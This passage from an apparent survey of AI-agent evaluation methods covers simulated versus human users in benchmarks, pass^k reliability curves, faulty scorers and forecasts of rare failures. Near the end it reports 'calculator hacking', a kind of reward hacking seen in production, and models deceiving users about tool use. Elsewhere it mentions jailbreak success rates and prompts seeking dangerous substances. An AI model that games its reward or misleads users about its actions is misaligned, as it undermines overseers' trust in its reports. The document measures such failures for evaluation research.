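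Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first compared four user models, with GPT-4o as the agent on 115 shop tasks. Average success over three runs ranged from 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the user to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If all four user models had the same effect on success, variation between runs would produce a gap of more than seven points between the highest and lowest averages only 5% of the time. The results imply a standard deviation of about four points between user models, close to the estimate from UserProxyBench.

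For the human comparison, Seshadri and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, with about 40 in most groups. Each participant attempted four of 18 tasks. The researchers had picked three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, based on how many of five trials passed when GPT-4o played both agent and user. The agent succeeded in 45.2% of conversations with the American participants and 50.0% of the simulated trials. The simulated figure comes from only 90 trials, so the difference has a standard error of about four points and could be due to chance.

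They put more weight on differences between difficulty levels. On tasks the agent never passed in simulation, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks it passed in three of five simulated trials, it succeeded with 39.0%. The gap between simulated and actual success rates averaged 15.1 points across levels. They conclude that simulation underestimates the agent on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderate ones.

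Part of this pattern is the selection effect that Sediqin and colleagues saw on reruns, because an agent tends to do better with any new users on tasks picked because it failed them. If success probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, tasks with no passes in five trials would have an average success probability of 14%, and even a simulated user that matched people perfectly would show an average gap of about 11 points. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated user to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, but by the same reasoning, repeating the original trials would have moved about 11 by chance.

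The differences between groups of people are more convincing. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of White participants who spoke Standard American English and 39.4% of Black participants who spoke African American Vernacular English. This difference remained significant after adjustment for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It is also larger than the gap between simulated users and American participants as a whole, so a simulated user has no single human success rate to match.

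Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) ran a larger comparison in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They recruited 451 people in the United States to play the customer across all 165 τ-bench tasks, with three conversations per task and GPT-5.2 as the agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of these conversations. Its success rate was higher, up to 77.8%, with most of the general-purpose models they tried as simulated users. It was lower with four models trained to imitate users or human conversation, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to poor role-playing.

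The human figure has a standard error of at most 2.2 points, so the 14-point gap is too large to be luck alone. However, it is the largest gap among 31 user models, and if all 31 had the same true score, luck would still put the best measured score about four points above the average.

Conversations with people were also harder for the agent. When the agent asked for a name, a postcode and an order number, one participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", while GPT-4o answered in full sentences and said it couldn't remember the order number. People wrote three words or fewer in 29% of their messages, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, and were polite about a third as often.

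A user model can reproduce the success rates seen with human users without sounding human. Zhou and colleagues grouped the tasks by difficulty and measured the average gap between success rates with simulated and human users. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the simulated user, the gap was 8.1 points, the same as between different groups of human participants. Yet this model had one of the lowest scores for overall resemblance to people.

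Both studies may understate how well an agent would do with real customers, because participants had to follow a script. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with human users and 45 with simulated users, and blamed the user alone for 62% of the human failures and 40% of the simulated ones. A trial fails if the participant forgets the second half of the instructions, a mistake real customers can't make because they aren't following any. Zhou and colleagues reduced this problem by discarding conversations in which a judging model rated the participant's role-playing as poor.

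### Studies that found small effects

*DUMA-Bench* (Aleksandrov, Kochnev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents resist attacks such as phishing and false claims of identity. The agents passed 71.6% of trials with the simulated user's temperature at 0, 71.9% at 0.5 and 73.0% at 1.0. Each setting had 1,575 trials, and none of the differences was significant.

This is good evidence that the temperature has little effect on the average across these 35 tasks. It doesn't show the effect of the user model, because GPT-4o-mini played the user throughout. It also doesn't show how much the user's wording changes results between trials. An evaluator would need the within-task variance at each temperature to estimate that.

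Adding a simulated user to the test raised the share of successful attacks from 26.9% to 41.1%, a far larger effect than changing the user's temperature had. Aleksandrov and colleagues point out that adding the user also turned the test into a longer conversation, so the user may not be the only cause of the increase.

In *AppWorld-UL*, Chen, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) tested three different models as the simulated user. Their 516 tasks involve everyday apps for shopping, email and music, and the agent must ask the user about missing information, obstacles or risky steps. With GPT-5.5 as the agent, the success rate was 39.2% when GPT-4.1 played the user, 41.8% when GPT-5.5 did and 44.5% when GPT-5 did. They conclude that the choice of user model matters little.

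Chance could easily produce a gap of 5.3 points in a test of this size, so the result is consistent with no effect. But three user models are too few to rule out a large effect. If the true standard deviation across user models were five points, as in UserProxyBench, three of them would still produce scores this close together about a fifth of the time.

Some evidence suggests that the choice of simulated user affects comparisons between agents less than it affects their scores. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), a test of assistants that offer help unasked, reports that changing the user model did not change the ranking of assistants. However, success rates in its main test ranged from 3% to 42%, and a shift of several points would not close gaps that wide. In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), the main effect kept 95% of its size when models from three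 different families played the user.

*Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compares two closely matched copies of a small model, trained with different user models and tested with both. Here, by contrast, which copy did better depended on the user model in the test and on the length of training. The test had 34 tasks with three trials of each, and each copy was trained only once, so this result could be due to chance. The paper draws no lasting conclusion from it.

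### Why the estimates differ

The effect in AppWorld-UL is small most likely because its simulated user has little freedom. Chen and colleagues give the user a fixed list of questions and answers. The user model decides whether the agent's question matches one on the list, and if so, it gives the listed answer in its own words. Otherwise it deflects, for example by telling the agent to decide. Chen and colleagues read 312 of these replies and found only four mistakes.

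In τ-bench, the user model controls what it reveals and when the conversation ends, so it can drop part of the request, accept an incomplete result or stop early. These are the breaches that hurt the agent's results most in UserProxyBench. A simulated user that only answers questions has few opportunities to commit them.

The range of user models probably matters too. Jain and Sandhu tested models from several developers, including one that did much worse than the rest, while Chen and colleagues used three OpenAI models. The source of difficulty could also matter. On the banking tasks, where the agent must find the rules in a large document collection, changing the user model made almost no difference.

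Restricting the simulated user makes a test more repeatable but removes some of the difficulty that real customers create. An operator who wants to know whether a software update made an agent worse may prefer a restricted user. An operator who wants to predict performance with customers who are vague or change their minds needs a simulated user with more freedom, and evidence that it behaves like those customers.

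### When trials share a fault

Trials can share several conditions, including the user model, although the usual formulas assume that trials are independent. Mustahsan and colleagues list retries, time limits and outside services among the sources of variation between trials, but one failure in any of these can affect many trials at once.

Suppose an agent would pass every trial of 50 tasks run eight times each, but an outage makes 40 consecutive conversations fail. The average success rate is 90%. If the evaluator runs all eight trials of a task before starting the next, the outage can make every trial of five tasks fail, and pass^8 is also 90%. If the evaluator runs every task once and then starts again, the outage causes one failure in each of 40 tasks, and pass^8 is 20%. The second order makes the fault easier to find, because the pass rate drops sharply in one round.

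Providers can also update the agent, the user model or the judge during a test without changing the model's name. If the evaluator tests one agent before the update and another after it, the comparison includes the effect of the update. Alternating the agents within each round spreads the effect over both.

Cached responses create copies that look like separate trials. Some software stores a model's reply and returns it whenever the same request comes in again. If this happens at every step, eight trials are one trial recorded eight times. Eight independent passes would put the lower 95% bound on p at 0.69, but a single pass puts it at only 0.05. Identical transcripts are a warning sign, especially if the replies arrived unusually fast. (Many providers also reuse their processing of a repeated prompt while generating a new reply, which is harmless.)

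Scoring errors are more dangerous because they can repeat across every task, agent and user model. Chen (2026), in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable*, found such an error in a test of four agents on 30 τ-bench shop tasks. The test used six user models and two languages and ran each combination three times, giving 4,320 conversations. The recorded success rate was 94.3%, with a 95% interval of 93.6% to 95.0% if the conversations are treated as independent.

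The correct figure was 65.5%, which Chen found by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. τ-bench's scoring function works out the right final state by carrying out the correct actions on the database, and it leaves the database in that state. This causes no errors in τ-bench's own software, which doesn't read the database again. But Chen's software scored each conversation a second time after it had ended, so it often compared the correct answer with itself.

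The fault also changed the ranking. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash had the highest recorded score, 98.0%, but fell to third place with about 64% after the correction. More trials would have narrowed the interval but not moved it closer to 65.5%. Using six user models didn't help either, because the same program scored all the runs.

Chen proposes testing the scorer on conversations with known results. It must pass a conversation with the correct actions and fail one in which the agent says goodbye without making a required change. The faulty scorer passed conversations of the second kind, so including just one would have exposed the error before the test began.

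### Separating the sources of error

An evaluator could measure the effect of the user model by running every combination of task, agent and user model several times. With 50 tasks, two agents, four user models and four trials of each combination, this takes 1,600 conversations. Variation between trials of the same combination gives the within-task variance. Differences between user models beyond what this variance explains give V_user, and the results also show whether the gap between the agents depends on the user model. With only four user models, the estimate of their spread would be rough, with a 95% interval for the standard deviation from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate.

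The simulated user's freedom in answering may explain the difference between UserProxyBench and AppWorld-UL. Repeating the experiment with the same user models restricted to a fixed list of answers would test this. If the explanation is correct, the gaps between user models should shrink on the same tasks.

Finding out whether simulated users as a group are too easy requires people to attempt the same tasks with the same agents, so neither experiment would show it. If the agent's success rate is around 60% and the simulated figure is already precise, about 190 human conversations give an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap. Detecting a five-point gap with the same probability takes about 750. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents broadly with simulated users, then asking people to attempt a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain. Their design, which uses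 three people per task, would also allow an estimate of pass^3 with human users.

Automatic checks of a simulated user are cheaper, but they miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, introduced ten faults into simulated users helping agents build apps, games and other products. Three existing sets of checks caught six, five and six of the ten. All three missed a user that favoured one agent, a fault that changed the agents' ranking. Users who approved broken work even received higher combined scores from these checks than normal users did. A new set of checks caught all ten, but its designers already knew which faults the older checks had missed.

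## Whether a reliability curve can be extended to deployment volumes

An agent that passes a test of a few hundred conversations may go on to handle ten thousand a week. The number of customers it will fail doesn't depend on the reliability curve's value at k = 10,000, so an operator doesn't need to extend the curve from k = 8 to predict that number.

### Expected failures

In N conversations, the expected number of failures is

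N × sum of wᵢ × (1 − pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the agent's success probability on request i and wᵢ is that request's share of real traffic. No power of p above the first appears, so the operator needs only the average success rate, weighted by traffic. Twice as many conversations bring twice as many expected failures.

Suppose routine requests make up 95% of traffic and fail 0.1% of the time, while hard requests make up the other 5% and fail 30% of the time. The weighted failure rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.3, or about 1.6%, so the operator should expect about 160 failures in 10,000 conversations. A test with equal numbers of routine and hard tasks would have an average failure rate of about 15%, which would predict about 1,500 failures.

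The evaluator can still test hard and routine requests in equal numbers and apply the weights afterwards. With 200 conversations of each, the failure rate on hard requests has a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, or 16 failures per 10,000 conversations overall. The routine requests would probably produce no failures in the test. By the bound for clean tests, their failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, which would add about 140 failures per 10,000 conversations. Most of the uncertainty about the total therefore comes from the routine requests.

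The mix of requests can also change. If hard requests grow from 5% to 10% of traffic, expected failures rise from 160 to 309 with the same agent.

Failure rates from deliberately hard tests need the most care when extended to deployment. *Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) describes 10,000 turns of simulated healthcare and finance conversations full of traps, in which agents made 4,179 errors. The paper warns that this 41.8% is not an expected failure rate in production. If one real turn in 200 contained such a trap, and agents erred at the same rate, traps would cause errors in about 0.2% of turns.

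Using 1 − pass^k as the failure rate gives a meaningless forecast. Even a request that fails 0.1% of the time has almost no chance of passing 10,000 times in a row, so 1 − pass^10,000 is practically 1 for both the agent in the example and a much worse one.

Pass^k applies when the same request recurs k times. If 10,000 conversations a week are spread evenly over 200 kinds of request, each kind recurs 50 times, so k is 50. The operator can then expect 200 × pass^50 kinds to have no failures that week. A kind with p = 0.999 has a 95% chance of having none, and one with p = 0.99 has a 61% chance. Most tests run far fewer than 50 trials, so even k = 50 requires extending the curve.

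### The shape of the curve

Pass^k is the average of p^k over tasks, or the kth moment of the distribution of p. If a task has a small failure rate f, its p^k is close to e^(−kf). For a failure rate of 0.1%, p^k is about 0.90 at k = 100, 0.37 at k = 1,000 and almost zero at k = 10,000. As k grows, tasks with failure rates well above 1/k add almost nothing to the average, so the curve increasingly depends on how many tasks have p very close to 1. It eventually levels off at the share of tasks the agent never fails.

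A beta distribution with parameters a and b is a common model for how p varies across tasks. It gives

pass^k = a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + k − 1)/(a + b + k − 1)

which falls roughly as k^(−b) once k is large. The smaller b is, the more tasks crowd close to p = 1 and the more slowly the curve falls. In the beta example used for trial budgets (a = 4, b = 1), pass^k is 4/(4 + k), which falls from 0.80 at k = 1 to 0.33 at k = 8 and 0.04 at k = 100. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2 the average success rate is also 0.80, but pass^k is 0.56 at k = 8 and still 0.34 at k = 100.

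Most research on this kind of curve concerns pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes. The chance that all k attempts fail is 1 − pass@k, and exchanging "pass" and "fail" turns it into pass^k, the chance that all k attempts pass. Results about one measure therefore carry over to the other. For jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model into breaking its rules), the exchange is hardly needed, because if an attack counts as a success when the model gives in, the chance that all k attacks fail is already the model's pass^k at refusing.

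In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) used data on mathematics problems and jailbreaks to explain the shape of these curves. On any single problem, the chance that all k attempts fail shrinks exponentially with k, but the average over many problems often shrinks only as a power of k. They proved that the average shrinks this way if the density of success probabilities near zero follows a power law and, under mild conditions, only if it does.

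If the density of tasks near p = 1 is about C × (1 − p)^(b − 1), then for large k, pass^k is about C × Γ(b) × k^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial. For the beta distribution with a = 4 and b = 1, C is 4 and Γ(1) is 1, so pass^k is about 4/k, close to the exact value of 4/(4 + k).

Llama 3 8B was the one exception to the pattern in the jailbreak data. The share of prompts on which it resisted every attack fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that attackers eventually succeeded on all 159 prompts, so no group of nearly unbreakable prompts slowed the decline.

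### What a few trials leave open

If an agent always passes 60% of its tasks and always fails the rest, its pass^8 and pass^1000 are both 0.600. If it instead has a 0.999 probability of passing each trial of the tasks in that 60%, pass^8 barely changes, to 0.595, but pass^1000 drops to 0.22.

A typical test could not distinguish these agents. With 50 tasks and eight trials of each, the 30 good tasks get 240 trials in total, and the second agent would pass all 240 trials 79% of the time. Each good task would need about 100 trials to give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure across the 30 tasks.

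More tasks would eventually separate these two agents, because their pass^8 values differ slightly. But some pairs of agents can't be separated at a given number of trials per task, however many tasks the evaluator adds. For example, if p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 for one agent, and is 0.7887 on half the tasks and 0.2113 on the rest for another, three trials per task can't distinguish them. Each agent is expected to pass no trials on a quarter of the tasks, one on a quarter, two on a quarter and all three on a quarter. Yet pass^20 is 0.048 for the first agent and 0.004 for the second, and by k = 100 the first agent's score is hundreds of millions of times higher.

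Singh and Singh prove that pairs like this exist for every number of trials. If the tasks are random draws from a population, then n trials per task determine pass^1 to pass^n and nothing else about the distribution of p. Adding tasks makes the estimates of those n values more precise, but estimating pass^k for k above n requires more trials per task. Milletarì and Kundu cite another 2026 paper, Pahan Dewasurendra's *Extrapolation is an assumption*, which studies the limits of forecasting pass@k beyond the number of attempts observed.

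One exception is when pass^2 exactly equals pass^1, because p must then be 0 or 1 on every task and the whole curve is flat. But an evaluator can't establish exact equality from data, as the agent with p = 0.999 shows.

The GPT 5.4 agent that Kang and colleagues tested on τ²-bench had a pass^1 of 0.80 and a pass^4 of 0.60. If those figures are exact, pass^k must lie between the lowest and highest values in the table. The table also shows the forecast from the beta distribution that matches both figures (a = 1.2, b = 0.3).

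| k | Lowest possible pass^k | Beta forecast | Highest possible pass^k |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| 100 | below 0.001 | 0.24 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 0.12 | 0.56 |

The agent would reach the top of each range if it always passed 56% of the tasks and passed the others about half the time. It would reach the bottom if it had a 0.91 chance of passing each trial on 88% of the tasks and always failed the rest. Knowing pass^2 and pass^3 would narrow the ranges. Even without them, doubling k from 4 to 8 gives a usable estimate, but extending it to 100 leaves a range too wide to be useful.

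Singh and Singh also give a simpler range that accounts for the limited number of tasks. When k is larger than n, pass^k lies between (pass^n)^(k/n) and pass^n. It equals the lower bound if all tasks are equally reliable, and the upper bound if every task is either always passed or always failed. The evaluator calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share of tasks passed n times in n, then raises its lower end to the power k/n and leaves its upper end unchanged. In the BC-Bench results, where an agent fixed 51 of 101 bugs in all five runs, the interval for pass^5 was 40% to 61%, which gives a range of 3% to 61% for pass^20.

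To see how wide the range is on real problems, Singh and Singh used a public data set with 10,000 attempts at each of more than 100 problems. The table shows the share of problems that a model would fail 1,000 times in a row, which is pass^1000 with passes and failures swapped. The possible ranges assume that the evaluator has unlimited problems but only 16 or 64 attempts at each.

| Problems and model | Actual share | Possible range, 16 attempts | Possible range, 64 attempts |
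|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-8B | 6.7% | 0.09% to 16.8% | 6.6% to 6.8% |
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 3.1% | 0.003% to 7.6% | 3.1% to 3.2% |
| School mathematics, Llama-3-70B | 0.21% | 0.21% to 0.48% | 0.21% |
| Competitive programming, Llama-3-70B | 71.3% | 50.3% to 77.5% | 71.3% |

With 64 attempts the ranges nearly vanish, but calculating them requires knowing extremely precisely how often each number of successes occurs. The computer's usual 16 digits of precision were not enough at 64 attempts for any of the four cases, and a real test has sampling error in the second or third digit. For the first row, with 128 problems and 16 attempts at each, the simpler range would typically run from practically zero to 42%. Singh and Singh describe a tighter method for limited numbers of problems but haven't implemented it.

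### Forecasts from a fitted distribution

Other researchers accept that they need an assumption and try to choose a good one. They fit a distribution to the success probabilities and use it to calculate the rest of the curve.

Schaeffer and colleagues fitted distributions with an adjustable maximum, because on most of their data sets no problem had a success probability near 1. In tests on synthetic data, this method estimated the power law's exponent with about a tenth of the relative error of fitting a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. It needed 100 to 10,000 times fewer attempts to reach the same accuracy. On real data, they checked only that the two methods roughly agreed when given all the attempts, which doesn't show how well either would forecast from a few.

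Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, forecast pass@k for k up to 1,000 from at most about a hundred attempts per problem, then compared the forecasts with results from 10,000 attempts. The straight-line method did badly, often predicting pass rates above 100%. This was partly because the points on the line all come from the same attempts and so share the same errors, and partly because a curve can follow one power law at small k and a different one at large k. The earlier distribution method, from Schaeffer and colleagues, consistently underestimated success at large k. A beta distribution fitted directly to the counts was the most accurate across the models and data sets.

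Kazdan and colleagues also give each new attempt to the problem with the fewest successes so far, because the pass@k curve at large k depends on the hardest problems. For pass^k, the equivalent is to run more trials of the tasks with the fewest failures, which an evaluator may be inclined to leave alone. Stopping each task at its first failure has a similar effect. Their allocation helped a great deal in some simulations, but on real data they couldn't separate its benefit from that of the beta fit.

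Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that even with unlimited attempts, the forecast need not approach the true value, because the real success probabilities may not follow a beta distribution. Singh and Singh fitted beta distributions to their four cases at 64 attempts, and the accuracy of the forecasts varied widely. For the programming problems, the forecast share of problems failed 1,000 times in a row was 6% above the best estimate. For the two sets of competition mathematics, it was 33% and 43% too high. For the school mathematics problems, the forecast was 0.001%, but the true value was about 0.2%. One problem, which the model solved 13 times in 10,000, accounted for all of that 0.2%. The model solved each of the other problems more than a fifth of the time, and a beta distribution fitted to those gives almost no probability to a problem that the model so rarely solves.

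Results from Thinkingbox-Bench allow a rough check of how well a beta distribution describes agents. For each model, we can fit the distribution to its average success rate and its share of tasks passed in all 20 trials, then compare the predicted and actual numbers of tasks never passed. The prediction is 149 for GPT-6 Astra, and the actual number was 147. For Kimi-K3, the prediction is 29 and the actual number was 31. For GPT-5.4, the prediction is 27, but the actual number was 45. The beta distribution therefore describes some agents well and others poorly, even within the range of k that the trials cover.

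A beta forecast is reasonable to publish alongside the range of possible values when k is somewhat larger than the number of trials. But a forecast for k = 1,000 from eight trials would mostly reflect the choice of distribution.

### Forecasting the worst request

An operator worried about a severe failure may care less about the average than about the most dangerous of the thousands of requests that customers will send. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how dangerous that request would be from a much smaller test in which nothing had gone wrong.

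They measured the probability e that each prompt would produce the unwanted behaviour. Each prompt gets a score of −ln(−ln e), which rises with e. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests that for the highest scores

ln(share of prompts with a higher score) ≈ a × score + b

Jones and colleagues fitted this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Suppose that, among 1,000 test prompts, the tenth most dangerous has a 0.06% chance of causing the behaviour and the most dangerous has a 1.1% chance. These chances correspond to scores of −2.0 and −1.5, so the highest score should rise by 0.5 each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Among 100,000 prompts, it should be about −0.5, which corresponds to a 19% chance.

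Their main experiment used prompts that asked for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 100, 500 or 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to produce a bad output. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by a factor of at least about 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the average difference between the forecast and true probabilities was still less than two percentage points. Forecasts of the chance of at least one bad output in the whole deployment, based on 1,000 prompts, were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

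In these experiments the test prompts and the deployment prompts came from the same source. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tested the method on real users' prompts marked as toxic and measured danger as the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one case, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts to only 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60.

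Schwarzer and Niekum trace the error to several causes. Chance variation in the highest test scores usually makes the forecast too high. If the scores curve away from the straight line, the forecast can be too high or too low. The worst underestimates can occur when deployment includes a rare kind of input that the test set happens to lack, because a line fitted to ordinary inputs carries no information about the rare ones.

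Schwarzer and Niekum demonstrated this with a simple agent that moves through a grid towards a goal and must avoid traps. About 0.15% of the grids contained many traps, and the rest had none. A test set of 96 grids usually included no grids with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. They designed the grids to make the forecast fail, so the experiment shows how underestimates arise but not how common they are.

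The proposed remedy is to retrain the agent until its highest scores fall on the line. In the grid, retraining reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 and made the worst case less severe. A company that rents a model usually can't retrain it this way.

The method is also hard to apply to customer-service agents because it needs a risk score for every request, including those with no observed failures. Jones and colleagues could mostly calculate their probabilities directly from the model's output. For an agent that holds a conversation and uses tools, the evaluator has to estimate them by repeated trials. A request with no violations in eight trials gets an estimated probability of zero, so it has no score. Some of these requests might well be among the ten most dangerous in the test.

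Statisticians have a related method for predicting how many kinds of failure remain undiscovered. *STADS* (2018) treats software testing like an ecologist's survey of species, in which each new test may reveal a new kind of behaviour. It reports a rule of thumb from ecology that such predictions should extend to no more than twice the original sample. It also cites a proof that prediction is possible up to about ln(n) times the original sample size, n. After 400 test conversations, the rule of thumb allows predictions for up to 800 conversations, and the proof for up to about 2,400. Both limits are well short of a week's traffic in the example, and the predictions cover only the number of kinds of failure, not how often each one occurs.

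### Forecasts checked against production traffic

Replaying real traffic avoids most of this extrapolation. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the last reply from each and had a model awaiting release write a new one. The sample weights each kind of request by how often users send it, as the formula for expected failures requires. A judging model checked the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing forbidden sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. After the release, they applied the same checks to real conversations with the new model.

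The study covered several releases in the GPT-5 series and about 1.3 million conversations. Across 60 combinations of release and misbehaviour, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the production rates. In the 13 comparable cases where a misbehaviour's rate changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12, and OpenAI's usual tests on difficult prompts did so in seven.

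Williams and colleagues compared replay's predicted rates with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Replay was more accurate for 11 of the 20 kinds but no better on average, mainly because many rates hardly changed between the two models. When a rate changed by at least half, replay was more accurate in 8 of 11 cases.

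The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its training scored it. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Over ten million replies, that would mean 3,520 cases instead of 170. Williams and colleagues found that most of their large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, especially in how tools behaved. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, due to changes in what users asked.

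For an agent that acts on a database, a replayed refund request is realistic only if the software also restores the customer's orders as they were when the request was made. Williams and colleagues report promising results from simulating tools, but their main forecasts covered only single replies in ChatGPT and left out its coding agent and business customers. They also used the same model to judge behaviour before and after release, so any misbehaviour it failed to detect would be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate.

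An operator who already has an agent in service can make both forecasts easily, because it has last month's violation rate and can replay the conversations. A company launching its first agent has neither. It could take realistic requests from conversations with human staff, but customers may write differently to a machine. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on a public collection of chatbot conversations were still informative, though less so than those based on OpenAI's own traffic.
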